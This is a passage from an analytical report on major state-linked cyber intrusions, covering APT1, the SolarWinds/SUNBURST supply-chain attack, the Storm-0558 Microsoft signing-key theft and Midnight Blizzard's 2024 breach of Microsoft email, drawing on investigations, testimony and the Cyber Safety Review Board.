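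Thinkst (2013), a security research company, objected that Mandiant had not published enough data for others to check that one group carried out all the intrusions. If Mandiant had mistakenly counted two groups as one, the thefts would still have happened, but the totals for APT1 would be too high.

The Internet Governance Project accepted that an organized team in Pudong had carried out the intrusions, probably with at least the government's tacit approval. But it wondered whether the team might be contractors working near the base, and why an army unit would spend time stealing commercial secrets.

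In the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Chinese companies hired Unit 61398 for computer services, and that a state-owned steel company had it build a secret database about the iron and steel industries. That would explain an army unit's interest in U.S. Steel. Prosecutors identify UglyGorilla as Wang Dong, the name Mandiant had also found, and say he was an officer of the unit. They also say the hackers typically switched on some of the web addresses their malware contacted when the working day began in Shanghai, and switched them off at lunchtime, in the evening and over the weekend. Around February 20, 2013, just after Mandiant's report came out, one of the conspirators changed the registration details of five of these addresses. SecurityWeek later reported that the group had cut back on some attacks and was looking for other tools.

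The indictment ranks above Mandiant's report on the Congressional Research Service's scale. Unit 61398 very likely carried out the thefts from the six named victims. It was probably also behind most of the intrusions into Mandiant's 141 victims, but for those the public still relies largely on Mandiant's judgment about which intrusions belonged together.

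## SolarWinds and the theft of Microsoft source code, 2019–2021

The software company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then delivered to thousands of customers. The hackers used the backdoor to break into a much smaller number of those customers, including the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant. They also read and copied some of Microsoft's source code.

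The attack is officially attributed to hackers affiliated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact, initial access vector*. The companies that investigated had less evidence. Their executives testified in February 2021 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that substantial evidence pointed to the Russian service and none pointed elsewhere. Kevin Mandia, by then FireEye's chief executive, said the methods fit Russia better than China, North Korea or Iran. CrowdStrike, the security company SolarWinds had hired to investigate, could not confirm that Russia was responsible but knew of nothing to suggest otherwise. The hackers had removed the traces in their software that might have identified them, so the public has to rely largely on the government's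 attribution.

### How the hackers got into SolarWinds

SolarWinds has never established how the hackers first got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which the company published about five months after the discovery, lists three likely routes. The hackers may have used a zero-day in another company's product, guessed a password (for example, by trying the same one on many accounts), or tricked an employee (for example, by phishing). The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, but not other routes. At the Senate hearing, its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, was asked about TeamCity, a program that SolarWinds used to build its software. He said there was no evidence that the hackers had come in that way, but the company had not eliminated the possibility.

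The date of the break-in is also uncertain. SolarWinds first estimated that the hackers got into its development environment on September 4, 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). A few months after that estimate, the company had evidence that they had been in its systems since at least January 2019. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor in December 2020, so the hackers had gone unnoticed for nearly two years.

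SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* reports that, once inside, the hackers took over one email account and used it to get into the accounts of particular business and technical staff. They then used employees' stolen credentials to reach the environment where engineers developed Orion. As at Google, the hackers got to the code through access that employees already had.

None of the three likely routes SolarWinds listed requires a willing insider, and the company does not mention one. But SolarWinds made the list without finding the actual route, and the hackers had deleted files and tampered with logs. An accomplice could therefore have helped them get in, though nothing points to one. The hackers also spent a long time searching email accounts and internal systems, which makes more sense if they had nobody inside to guide them.

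### How SUNSPOT put a backdoor into signed updates

In October 2019 the hackers added harmless code to a version of Orion to see whether it would reach the finished product, and it did. They then spent about four months preparing the real backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST, and a separate program called SUNSPOT to insert it.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the insertion worked. SUNSPOT ran in the background on a SolarWinds server that built Orion:

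1. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that carries out builds, was running.
2. If it was, SUNSPOT read MsBuild's instructions from the computer's memory to find out whether it was building Orion.
3. If so, SUNSPOT backed up a source file called InventoryManager.cs and replaced it with a version that contained SUNBURST.
4. MsBuild read the altered file and built the backdoor into Orion.
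5. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

The hackers took great care to avoid build errors, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if it exactly matched the version they had prepared for. The hackers also turned off warnings that their added code might have triggered, and gave themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a replacement.

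The hackers did not change SolarWinds' source code repository, so an engineer reviewing the code there would have seen nothing wrong. Customers had no easy way to spot the backdoor either. Software companies digitally sign their updates so that customers can check who made them and that nobody has altered them since they were signed. SolarWinds put its genuine signature on updates that already contained the backdoor, so the hackers did not need to steal the signing key.

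CrowdStrike found that the hackers had probably built their copy of SUNSPOT on February 20, 2020. SolarWinds released versions of Orion containing the backdoor between March and June. The hackers removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems in June, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, but customers who had installed an affected version still had it.

SolarWinds's build system was a crown jewel because customers give the company's software wide access to their networks. The hackers controlled the system well enough to change the product for months. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike found the tool that made the change, and FireEye independently found the altered code in its own copy of Orion. This evidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the theft of Google's login code.

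The hackers seem only to have spied, but they could have done far more damage. Smith reminded senators that in 2017 another part of the Russian government had used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to damage 10% of Ukraine's computers.

The hackers may also have stolen SolarWinds' source code. The company found that they had created and moved files that it believes contained code for Orion and other products, but it could not determine the files' contents.

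SolarWinds has since redesigned its build process. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. To repeat the attack, hackers would have to make the same change in all three.

### From 18,000 downloads to fewer than 100 victims

After a customer installed the update, SUNBURST waited for up to two weeks, which made it harder to connect suspicious traffic with the update. It then checked that it was on a real organization's network rather than a security researcher's computer. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that SUNBURST also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* found that the malware would not run if it detected certain security software.

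If its checks passed, SUNBURST contacted the hackers through a web address generated partly from information about the victim's network. The hackers could then decide whether to pursue that victim further. They ran many of their servers in US data centers, where the traffic looked more ordinary and the NSA may not monitor domestic networks.

SolarWinds' records show that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. This figure is higher than the number of victims, though news reports have often treated the two as the same. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. SolarWinds has not published a count of installations. It estimates that the hackers used SUNBURST to break into fewer than 100 customers, based on a sample of records of the web addresses that customers'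 servers looked up.

SolarWinds had an interest in reporting few victims, but the government's count is similar. In February 2021 the White House said that the campaign had affected nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that around 30% of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds, which would leave about 75 that the hackers could have reached through Orion.

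The hackers had several ways in besides Orion. Mandia said that password spraying was the most common in the cases FireEye was investigating. The security company Malwarebytes was also a victim, although it did not use SolarWinds' software, according to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*. The hackers also tried and failed to read CrowdStrike's email through a company that managed its Microsoft licenses.

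Smith said Microsoft's engineers thought at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. Senator Ron Wyden objected that such testimony made the hackers sound unstoppable. Orion could work without internet access, and the Internal Revenue Service had installed it on an offline server, so the backdoor there was harmless. Wyden asked why other agencies had not done the same, or used a firewall to block Orion's outgoing traffic.

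Mandia replied that FireEye's testers ran more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. That is a fair warning about firewalls in general, but it does not address Wyden's point about this backdoor, which was useless without a connection to the hackers. Blocking Orion's traffic would have stopped SUNBURST, but not password spraying or the hackers' other methods.

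### How FireEye discovered the campaign

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, explains that the first clue came in late November 2020, when an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when people buy new phones, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered one, which meant somebody else was using the account.

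FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. It announced the intrusion on December 8, before it knew how the hackers had got in. Their earliest trace was on a server that ran Orion, so FireEye's analysts took the software apart. The update had 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs, and the analysts had to work through more than a million lines of low-level code. Mandia told senators that this was the last place anyone would look, and that FireEye looked there only after following up every other lead.

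On December 12 FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor, and the next day FireEye published instructions for finding it. FireEye also discovered a kill switch that made the backdoor, SUNBURST, stop running, and triggered it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. This did not remove the hackers from networks where they had already set up other ways in.

SolarWinds had missed at least two earlier chances to find the backdoor. It later identified two customer reports of suspicious activity that may have been related. It had investigated one report with the customer and two security companies, but they did not find the cause.

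The hackers had been in FireEye's network for several months. They were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, though DW reported that the company had so far found no sign that they had stolen customer data.

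They did steal some of FireEye's "red team" tools, which its staff use to test customers' defenses by imitating hackers. None of the tools contained a zero-day. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures to help others detect or block them, and by late February 2021 it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools in an attack. The tools were valuable, but losing them did FireEye limited harm, so they were probably not its crown jewels.

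Even so, the FireEye breach is better evidence about remote hacking than the SolarWinds breach, because FireEye's investigators found out how the hackers got in. The hackers used an update that had a genuine signature and came from a supplier FireEye trusted. They did not need to recruit anyone at FireEye, which itself investigates hacks, or trick anyone there into opening an email.

### How forged tokens let the hackers into the cloud

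At many victims, the hackers wanted email and documents stored in Microsoft's cloud, but they first got into the victim's on-premises network. They could move from there to the cloud because of how many organizations handle logins.

An organization can run its own login server and set up a cloud service to accept logins from it. An employee logs in to that server, for example with a password and a code from their phone. The server then issues a signed token, in a format called SAML, which the cloud service accepts as proof of the employee's identity.

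According to Microsoft, the hackers first used SUNBURST to control a computer on the victim's network, then stole passwords and moved between machines until they had an administrator's account. They could then copy the signing key from the login server, or change the settings so that the cloud service would also trust tokens signed with their own key. Either way, they could forge a token for any employee and read that person's email.

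A stolen key gave the hackers access to a victim's cloud accounts without breaking into Microsoft's cloud itself. Each key belonged to one organization, so it opened only that organization's accounts.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, who had been at McAfee during Aurora, blamed limitations in Microsoft's login software and noted that this kind of attack had been publicly known since 2017. Smith replied that the hackers had forged tokens in only 15% of the cases Microsoft had examined, and only after gaining extensive control of the victim's network. But American investigators considered token forgery one of the hackers' main ways of collecting information, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Kept Going After Microsoft Until January*. Smith's figure may understate its importance, because a stolen signing key could open every mailbox in an organization. The hackers also used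 the technique outside the Orion campaign. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* mentions signs of it at organizations where investigators had not found an affected copy of Orion.

### What the hackers took from Microsoft

Microsoft also used Orion and found affected copies on its own network. In December 2020 it noticed unusual activity in a small number of internal accounts. Microsoft (2020) disclosed that the hackers had used one of these accounts to view source code in several repositories. The account did not have permission to change code, and Microsoft confirmed that nobody had changed any.

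In February 2021 Microsoft gave a fuller account. The hackers first viewed a source file in late November and lost their access when Microsoft secured the accounts. They kept trying to get back in until early January, after Microsoft had announced the intrusion. In most of the repositories they reached, they searched for particular terms and looked at only a few files. From a small number they downloaded code, which belonged to:

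- small subsets of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including parts of its service, security and identity code;
- a small subset of Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' devices;
- a small subset of Exchange, Microsoft's email server.

The hackers did not get into all the repositories for any one product, and they never saw the vast majority of Microsoft's code. Their search terms suggest they were looking for secrets, such as passwords or keys, that engineers had left in the code. Microsoft forbids its engineers to leave secrets there, and when it checked current and older versions of the code, it found no working credentials for its live systems.

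Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the hackers reached its production services or customer data. It also said they had failed to get privileged credentials or forge tokens for its corporate systems. Microsoft was reporting on its own investigation and had good reason to reassure its customers. But its account is more specific than anything Google published about Aurora, and Microsoft volunteered the damaging news that the hackers had copied identity code.

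Microsoft did not explain in either update how the hackers took over the internal accounts. They might have started from the copies of Orion or used one of their other methods. The hackers stole the code remotely through those accounts, but how they first got in remains unknown, as it does at SolarWinds.

Microsoft also argued that the loss did not matter much. Smith told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that every Microsoft employee could see the company's source code and that its security did not depend on keeping the code secret. But the Reuters story *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (Lincoln Daily News, 2021) described the code for checking users' identities as "closely guarded" and reported that the hackers had manipulated those programs at many of their victims.

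Smith was in a better position to know how many people could open the code, but widely accessible code can still be valuable to a thief. Hackers could search Microsoft's identity code for mistakes, as they could with Google's Gaia, even if Microsoft had prepared for the possibility that outsiders would read it. Smith also seemed to accept that access was too broad, since Microsoft's lobbyists did not need to see the code and fewer employees might have access in future.

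The hackers therefore copied part of a crown jewel at Microsoft, its identity code. There is no sign that they got all of it, or any of the signing keys, which would have been far more useful. The same Russian service broke into Microsoft's corporate systems again about three years later.

### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after the attack. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* notes that the SEC had never before sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity issue.

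On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds (Downes, Friedlander et al., 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). He found that the SEC's charges relied on "hindsight and speculation", according to The Record. But he let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over the alleged gap between what SolarWinds said about its security and what it did. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, the judge wrote that, on the SEC's account, the company generally did not enforce its password policies and had "glaring" weaknesses in its access controls.

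The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*, but did not complete it. On November 20, 2025, they asked the court to dismiss the rest of the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the dismissal is with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. It gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion. SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication.

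The allegations about passwords and access controls never went to trial, so it remains unclear how hard SolarWinds was to break into. If the SEC was right, the hackers took over the build system of a poorly defended company, and their success there is weaker evidence of what they could do to a well-defended one. Nobody has made a similar accusation against FireEye, but the hackers took much less from it.

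## The stolen Microsoft signing key, 2021–2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. The key could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, whereas each signing key stolen in the SolarWinds campaign gave access to the cloud accounts of one organization.

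Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and has since renamed it Antique Typhoon. Google links the group to Operation Aurora. Microsoft (2023) judged with moderate confidence that the hackers were based in China and were spying. They mostly worked Monday to Friday, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time.

Nobody seriously doubts that the group had the key. But Microsoft has never established how or when the group got it.

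### How a signing key, a token and a validation check work together

A signing key has two halves. Microsoft keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign tokens. It publishes the other half, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. When someone opens their email, five things should happen:

1. The user logs in to Microsoft's identity system, which issues a token with the user's name on it and signs it with the private key.
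2. The user's browser sends the token to the mail service.
3. The mail service checks the signature with the public key.
4. It also checks that this key has authority over this kind of account.
5. If the token passes both checks, the mail service opens the mailbox.

The fourth step is necessary because Microsoft runs two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. One handles consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses, and the other, now called Entra ID, handles business and government accounts. A consumer key can put a genuine signature on a State Department token, but it isn't authorized to sign tokens for government accounts.

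The mail service did not check tokens against the identity system's record of those it had issued, so it could accept a forged one.

### A key from 2016 that still worked

Regular replacement limits how long a stolen signing key stays useful. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had automated replacement for its business accounts, but in its consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, staff replaced keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no system to alert staff when the keys in use were getting old.

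The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed this because of problems with a project to strengthen the consumer key systems. In July 2023 Microsoft described the key as "inactive", meaning that its identity system no longer signed tokens with it. But other Microsoft services still accepted tokens signed with the key, so the hackers could use it.

Microsoft was due to retire the key in March 2021 but did not. It suspects that the hackers got the key through an intrusion that began the next month. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless to them.

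### Why a consumer key opened business mailboxes

The key should have worked only on consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked on business accounts. Some customers wanted applications that could serve both consumers and businesses, so in September 2018 Microsoft began to publish the public keys for both systems in one place. Microsoft told developers to check which kind of account each key covered, but the standard code it gave them checked only whether the signature was valid.

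In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's mail systems switched to the shared list of keys. They assumed that the standard code performed all the necessary checks, so they did not add the missing one. From then on, the mail service would open a business mailbox for anyone with a token signed by a consumer key.

If the hackers took the key in 2021, they had it before this flaw reached the mail service and could not have used it on the State Department's email until the following year. Microsoft does not know when they discovered what the key could do, but guesses that they found out by trial and error.

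After the hackers logged in with a forged token, Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email program, gave them a token for Exchange Online. A separate design flaw let them exchange each of these tokens for a new one. They used scripts to download messages and attachments, and sent the traffic through intermediate servers. Some of these servers were near the victims, probably to make the connections look normal.

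### What the hackers read

The hackers also got into 503 personal accounts connected with the 22 organizations, at least 391 of them in the United States. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. Other victims included four foreign government bodies, four educational organizations and three think tanks.

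The choice of victims suggests that the hackers wanted information about Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June. Several of the State Department mailboxes belonged to people preparing for the trip.

The security company Wiz concluded that the hackers could have used the key to forge tokens for many kinds of application besides email. Microsoft is confident that they used it only for email. It could check this because its own systems no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so every token with that signature was a forgery. The company thinks the hackers limited themselves to a few targets to avoid detection. It dates the first forged logins to May 15, 2023, but the board heard that they may have started earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

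The evidence that the hackers had a crown jewel is much stronger here than in the Google case, where the claim that hackers stole the login code depends on one unnamed source. Storm-0558 repeatedly signed tokens, which only someone with the private key could do. Microsoft also obtained the malware the group used to sign them.

### How the State Department discovered the intrusion

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion until a customer, the State Department, reported it. The department had bought a more expensive license that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security staff used the log to learn which applications normally opened the department's mail and how they behaved. They then wrote a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern.

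On June 15, 2023, the department's staff saw odd activity in the mail system, and the next day a rule called Big Yellow Taxi produced several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The department eventually identified 13 compromised accounts.

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the hackers were stealing properly issued tokens, most likely with malware on its customers' devices. Acting on this advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, especially Apple ones, and learned nothing useful from them.

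Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the hackers' access did not match any token in the company's own records. They suspected a stolen business key, and only on June 26 did they find that the signatures came from a consumer key seven years old. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with that key from its business email on June 27, finished replacing the key on June 29, and stopped the remaining consumer tokens on July 3. (The board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, but also that it discovered the problem two days later, so Microsoft's dates are more plausible.)

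The hackers tried to make new tokens with the invalidated key and failed. They then went back to phishing the people whose mail they had been reading, which suggests they had no other working key. But the board left open whether they had taken other keys or sensitive data.

The Commerce Department, by contrast, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23 and had not bought the better logs. Microsoft switched them on for the department but could not supply records it had never collected, so the department could not fully assess its losses. The board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for these logs. But State's license would have been of little use without the staff who wrote the rule, and the board heard that few organizations examine this log in detail.

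Some victims also missed the warnings. Bacon thought Microsoft's email telling him to change his password looked like a fraud. He changed it without using the link, and learned that he had been hacked when the FBI contacted him a month later.

### The 2021 intrusion through Affirmed Networks

Microsoft knows of only one other time that Storm-0558 got into its network, and that intrusion began at Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G mobile networks. Microsoft announced in March 2020 that it was buying Affirmed and completed the purchase on April 23. It believes that before the purchase, the hackers had singled out an Affirmed engineer for their knowledge of 5G and taken over the engineer's device.

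Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate account, which the engineer used from the compromised device. The hackers captured an authentication token and replayed it, presenting a copy as if they were the engineer. The token was genuine, unlike the forged ones of 2023. Microsoft's systems accepted it because they did not require the person presenting a token to prove that it was theirs.

The hackers had access through the engineer's account between April and August 2021. They opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and seemed to be looking for information on how Microsoft managed its cloud and login systems. Microsoft believes they reached sensitive data about authentication and identity.

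Nothing suggests that the engineer knew about the intrusion, so the engineer counts as a deceived employee. If Microsoft has the order of events right, the hackers may not have been after Microsoft when they took over the device. They were interested in 5G, and Microsoft, a much more valuable target, happened to buy the engineer's employer later.

Microsoft told the board that it checks some of the companies it buys for signs of compromise, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal. The board thought the failure to catch this device showed gaps in the process. It advised large companies to expect that firms they acquire will have weaker security and that hackers will target those firms between a deal's announcement and its completion.

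No direct evidence ties the 2021 intrusion to the theft of the key. Microsoft thinks the two are probably connected because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network. The hackers' interest in login systems fits that theory, but it fits equally well with a break-in that Microsoft never noticed, which could have happened as early as 2016, when the key was created. Microsoft did not notice the loss of the key, so it cannot be sure that it noticed every intrusion.

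### The crash-dump theory

In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that connected the two events. It said it kept its signing systems in an isolated production environment, which the keys were never supposed to leave. Staff needed dedicated accounts and secure workstations to get in, and they could not use email or browse the web there.

When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of what was in its memory so that engineers can find the fault. This copy is called a crash dump. In Microsoft's original account, the key escaped in four steps:

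1. In April 2021 a consumer signing system crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. The software should have removed any secrets from the dump. It left the key in because of a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order.
3. Microsoft moved the dump to a debugging environment on its corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Its scans for stray passwords and keys did not find the key there.
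4. Storm-0558 took over the engineer's account, which had access to the debugging environment, and copied the dump.

Microsoft admitted that it had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the fourth step, but called that step "the most probable mechanism". Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but said the company's post "raises as many questions as it answers".

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key, which was a more basic weakness in its published account than the missing logs. The company realized soon after publication that the account was inaccurate and told the board so in November 2023, but did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024.

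In its correction, Microsoft withdrew most of its original explanation. It now said that the race condition affected whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. It also said that moving dumps out had not been prohibited at the time, whereas the original post had called it standard practice. The corrected account described a way a key could have left the environment but gave no evidence that the stolen key had left that way.

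Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" remained that staff mistakes let the key leave the signing environment, and that the hackers then found it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineer's account. This is a looser version of the crash-dump theory, since the key could have left the signing environment without a crash dump. The board reports that Microsoft had come to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than the alternatives.

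Microsoft told the board that the errors in its September post were "not material". The board rightly disagreed, because customers who read the post would have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the security flaw, when it did not know where the flaw was.

The crash dump was one of 46 hypotheses Microsoft drew up. They ranged from a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption to an insider who had copied the key when Microsoft created it. Microsoft's insider investigation found no evidence of one. The company assigned teams to try to show how each theft could have happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. This work was still going on nine months after the discovery. *Securing our future*, Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, still refers only to the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

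A remote theft still seems the most likely explanation. Storm-0558 had spent years breaking into networks and stealing login data, and it had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, when the key was still valid. Microsoft also found no sign of a break-in at the signing system, which fits a copy having leaked. But this judgment rests on the group's habits and opportunities, which are much weaker evidence than what is known about how the hackers used the key afterward.

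### How the Review Board compared Microsoft with its rivals

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. Among other evidence, it cited defenses that other cloud companies had and Microsoft lacked.

Google had rebuilt its login system after Aurora so that it could check most tokens against a record of those it had issued. Amazon gives each customer separate secret keys for each user or role, and uses these to produce narrower signing keys. Each request to Amazon's cloud carries a signature that authorizes one specific action, so someone who intercepts the request can at most repeat that action. Oracle requires each customer organization to have its own key pair, which signs every request. A thief who stole one customer's key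 from Amazon or Oracle could not use it against all the other customers, the way Storm-0558 could use Microsoft's.

The comparison relies on what the three companies, all competitors of Microsoft, told the board about themselves, and it does not show that Storm-0558 would have failed against them. But the board's main criticisms do not depend on it. Microsoft had stopped replacing the keys, had no alarm for old ones and had left a check out of its mail service. The hackers could not have read any government agency's email without the missing check.

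The board recommended several protections and found that at least one major cloud company already used each of them:

- **Frequent automatic replacement.** The board suggests changing keys every month or so.
- **Separate keys for separate customers.** A thief then needs many keys to do what Storm-0558 did with one.
- **A record of issued tokens.** Google already kept one.
- **Tokens tied to one session or request.** The hackers could not have reused the Affirmed engineer's token from elsewhere.
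- **One shared library for checking tokens.** Individual teams would be less likely to leave out a check, as the mail developers did.
- **Isolated key storage.** Keys stay in separate systems that release them as little as possible.
- **Hidden markers in genuine tokens.** Hackers may learn to copy the marker, but until they do, its absence gives a forgery away.

The board also advised cloud companies to log all access to their signing keys and to keep the logs while the keys are in use and for at least two years afterward. Better logs would not have prevented the theft, but they might have shown how it happened. The other measures have drawbacks. Romans notes in *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure*, an article for CISA, that recording every token or tying it to a session makes systems more complex and more expensive to connect. Specialized hardware for storing keys can also slow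 systems down.

### How Microsoft has changed its key storage

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for consumer and business accounts into hardware security modules. According to TechTarget, the new system generates, stores and automatically replaces the keys in Microsoft's public cloud and its clouds for the US government.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. It can sign a token internally, so the key never enters an ordinary computer's memory, where a crash dump could capture it. But the board acknowledged that traditional modules may not be able to handle the volume of some services. If they can't, a company may have to release keys to other machines for signing.

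Those machines also need protection, so by April 2025 Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted while they run. It was moving the business service too, and in November 2025 it reported that about 95% of the business signing machines had been moved. It was also checking more than 94% of its internal business tokens with standard libraries. The April figure was 90% of tokens for its own apps, which may not be quite the same set. Microsoft had also split many of its keys so that each covered less, and had set a two-year minimum for keeping security logs.

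These changes closely match the board's recommendations. Microsoft says they reduce the risk from the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used, but it cannot confirm that they block the method the hackers actually used, because it does not know what that method was.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, gives no new figure for signing keys. It reports that Microsoft has isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one of its environments to another, up from about 94% in April 2025. Phishing-resistant login now covers 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations, but it would not have stopped the 2021 intrusion, because the hackers used a token instead of logging in. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the security program's objectives as having reached their targets and three more as close to doing so.

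Microsoft has also built security modules into individual servers in its cloud. It says these protect keys both in storage and while programs are using them. Microsoft offers the modules as a general feature of its cloud and does not say that its own login keys depend on them.

The US government has begun to write standards for other providers. An executive order of June 2025 kept an earlier instruction to produce guidelines on how cloud companies manage tokens and keys (Wiley Connect, *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*). That December, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) published a first draft for federal agencies and cloud companies, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*.

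## The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate systems, 2023–2024

In late November 2023, Russian hackers guessed the password to an old test account at Microsoft. From there they got into the email of senior executives, and later into some of the company's source code. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments say it belongs to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds campaign.

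Microsoft traced this intrusion from the first password to the executives' mailboxes, whereas it never found out how Chinese hackers got its signing key. It has disclosed much less about what the Russian hackers took after they reached the mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board cited the intrusion as a further sign of poor security management at Microsoft but did not investigate it, so the public account comes mostly from the company.

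### How the hackers got in

The account belonged to a test tenant that was not part of Microsoft's live services. A tenant is an organization's own section of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and settings. A correct password was enough to log in because the account did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

The hackers found the password by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A large spray produces many failed logins, which can set off alarms or lock the accounts. According to Microsoft, these hackers made only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections. Because the addresses changed constantly and ordinary people were using them too, blocking known hostile addresses would have done little to stop the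 attempts.

Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. Evidently nobody had applied those rules to the existing tenant. In its first public statement about the intrusion, Microsoft (2024) promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even if this disrupted its business.

### Why a test application could open corporate mailboxes

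The hackers used a test account, which should have been of almost no use to a spy, to find and take over an old test application that had far more access than the account itself.

The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's data on another service without knowing their password. For example, when an employee allows a scheduling app to read their calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token that covers only the calendar. An administrator can also approve an application for a whole organization, such as a program that archives everyone's email. That program logs in under its own identity and can open mailboxes without their owners doing anything.

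The test application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Anyone who controlled it could therefore cross from the test tenant to the systems that Microsoft's staff used every day. The hackers did this in four steps:

1. They created several OAuth applications of their own.
2. They created a new user account and used it to approve these applications in the corporate environment.
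3. They used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which lets an application open mailboxes in Exchange Online.
4. They logged in to Exchange Online through the new applications and copied email.

Microsoft does not explain who gave the test application so much access, or why. It also does not say why the hackers created new applications instead of reading the mail through the old one, but it notes that groups like this one use OAuth applications to hide their activity and to keep their access if they lose their original account.

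The hackers read a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, including those of senior executives and security and legal staff. They used applications that did not need the executives' passwords or phones, so better protection on the executives' own accounts would not have stopped them. At first they were looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, presumably to learn how much Microsoft knew about them.

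Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, says the company removed the hackers' access to the mailboxes on or about January 13.

### An old account at a company with large security resources

Microsoft had left the account without a second login factor and the application with too much access. The hackers did not need a zero-day or a phishing message. Microsoft stressed that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products, which may well be true.

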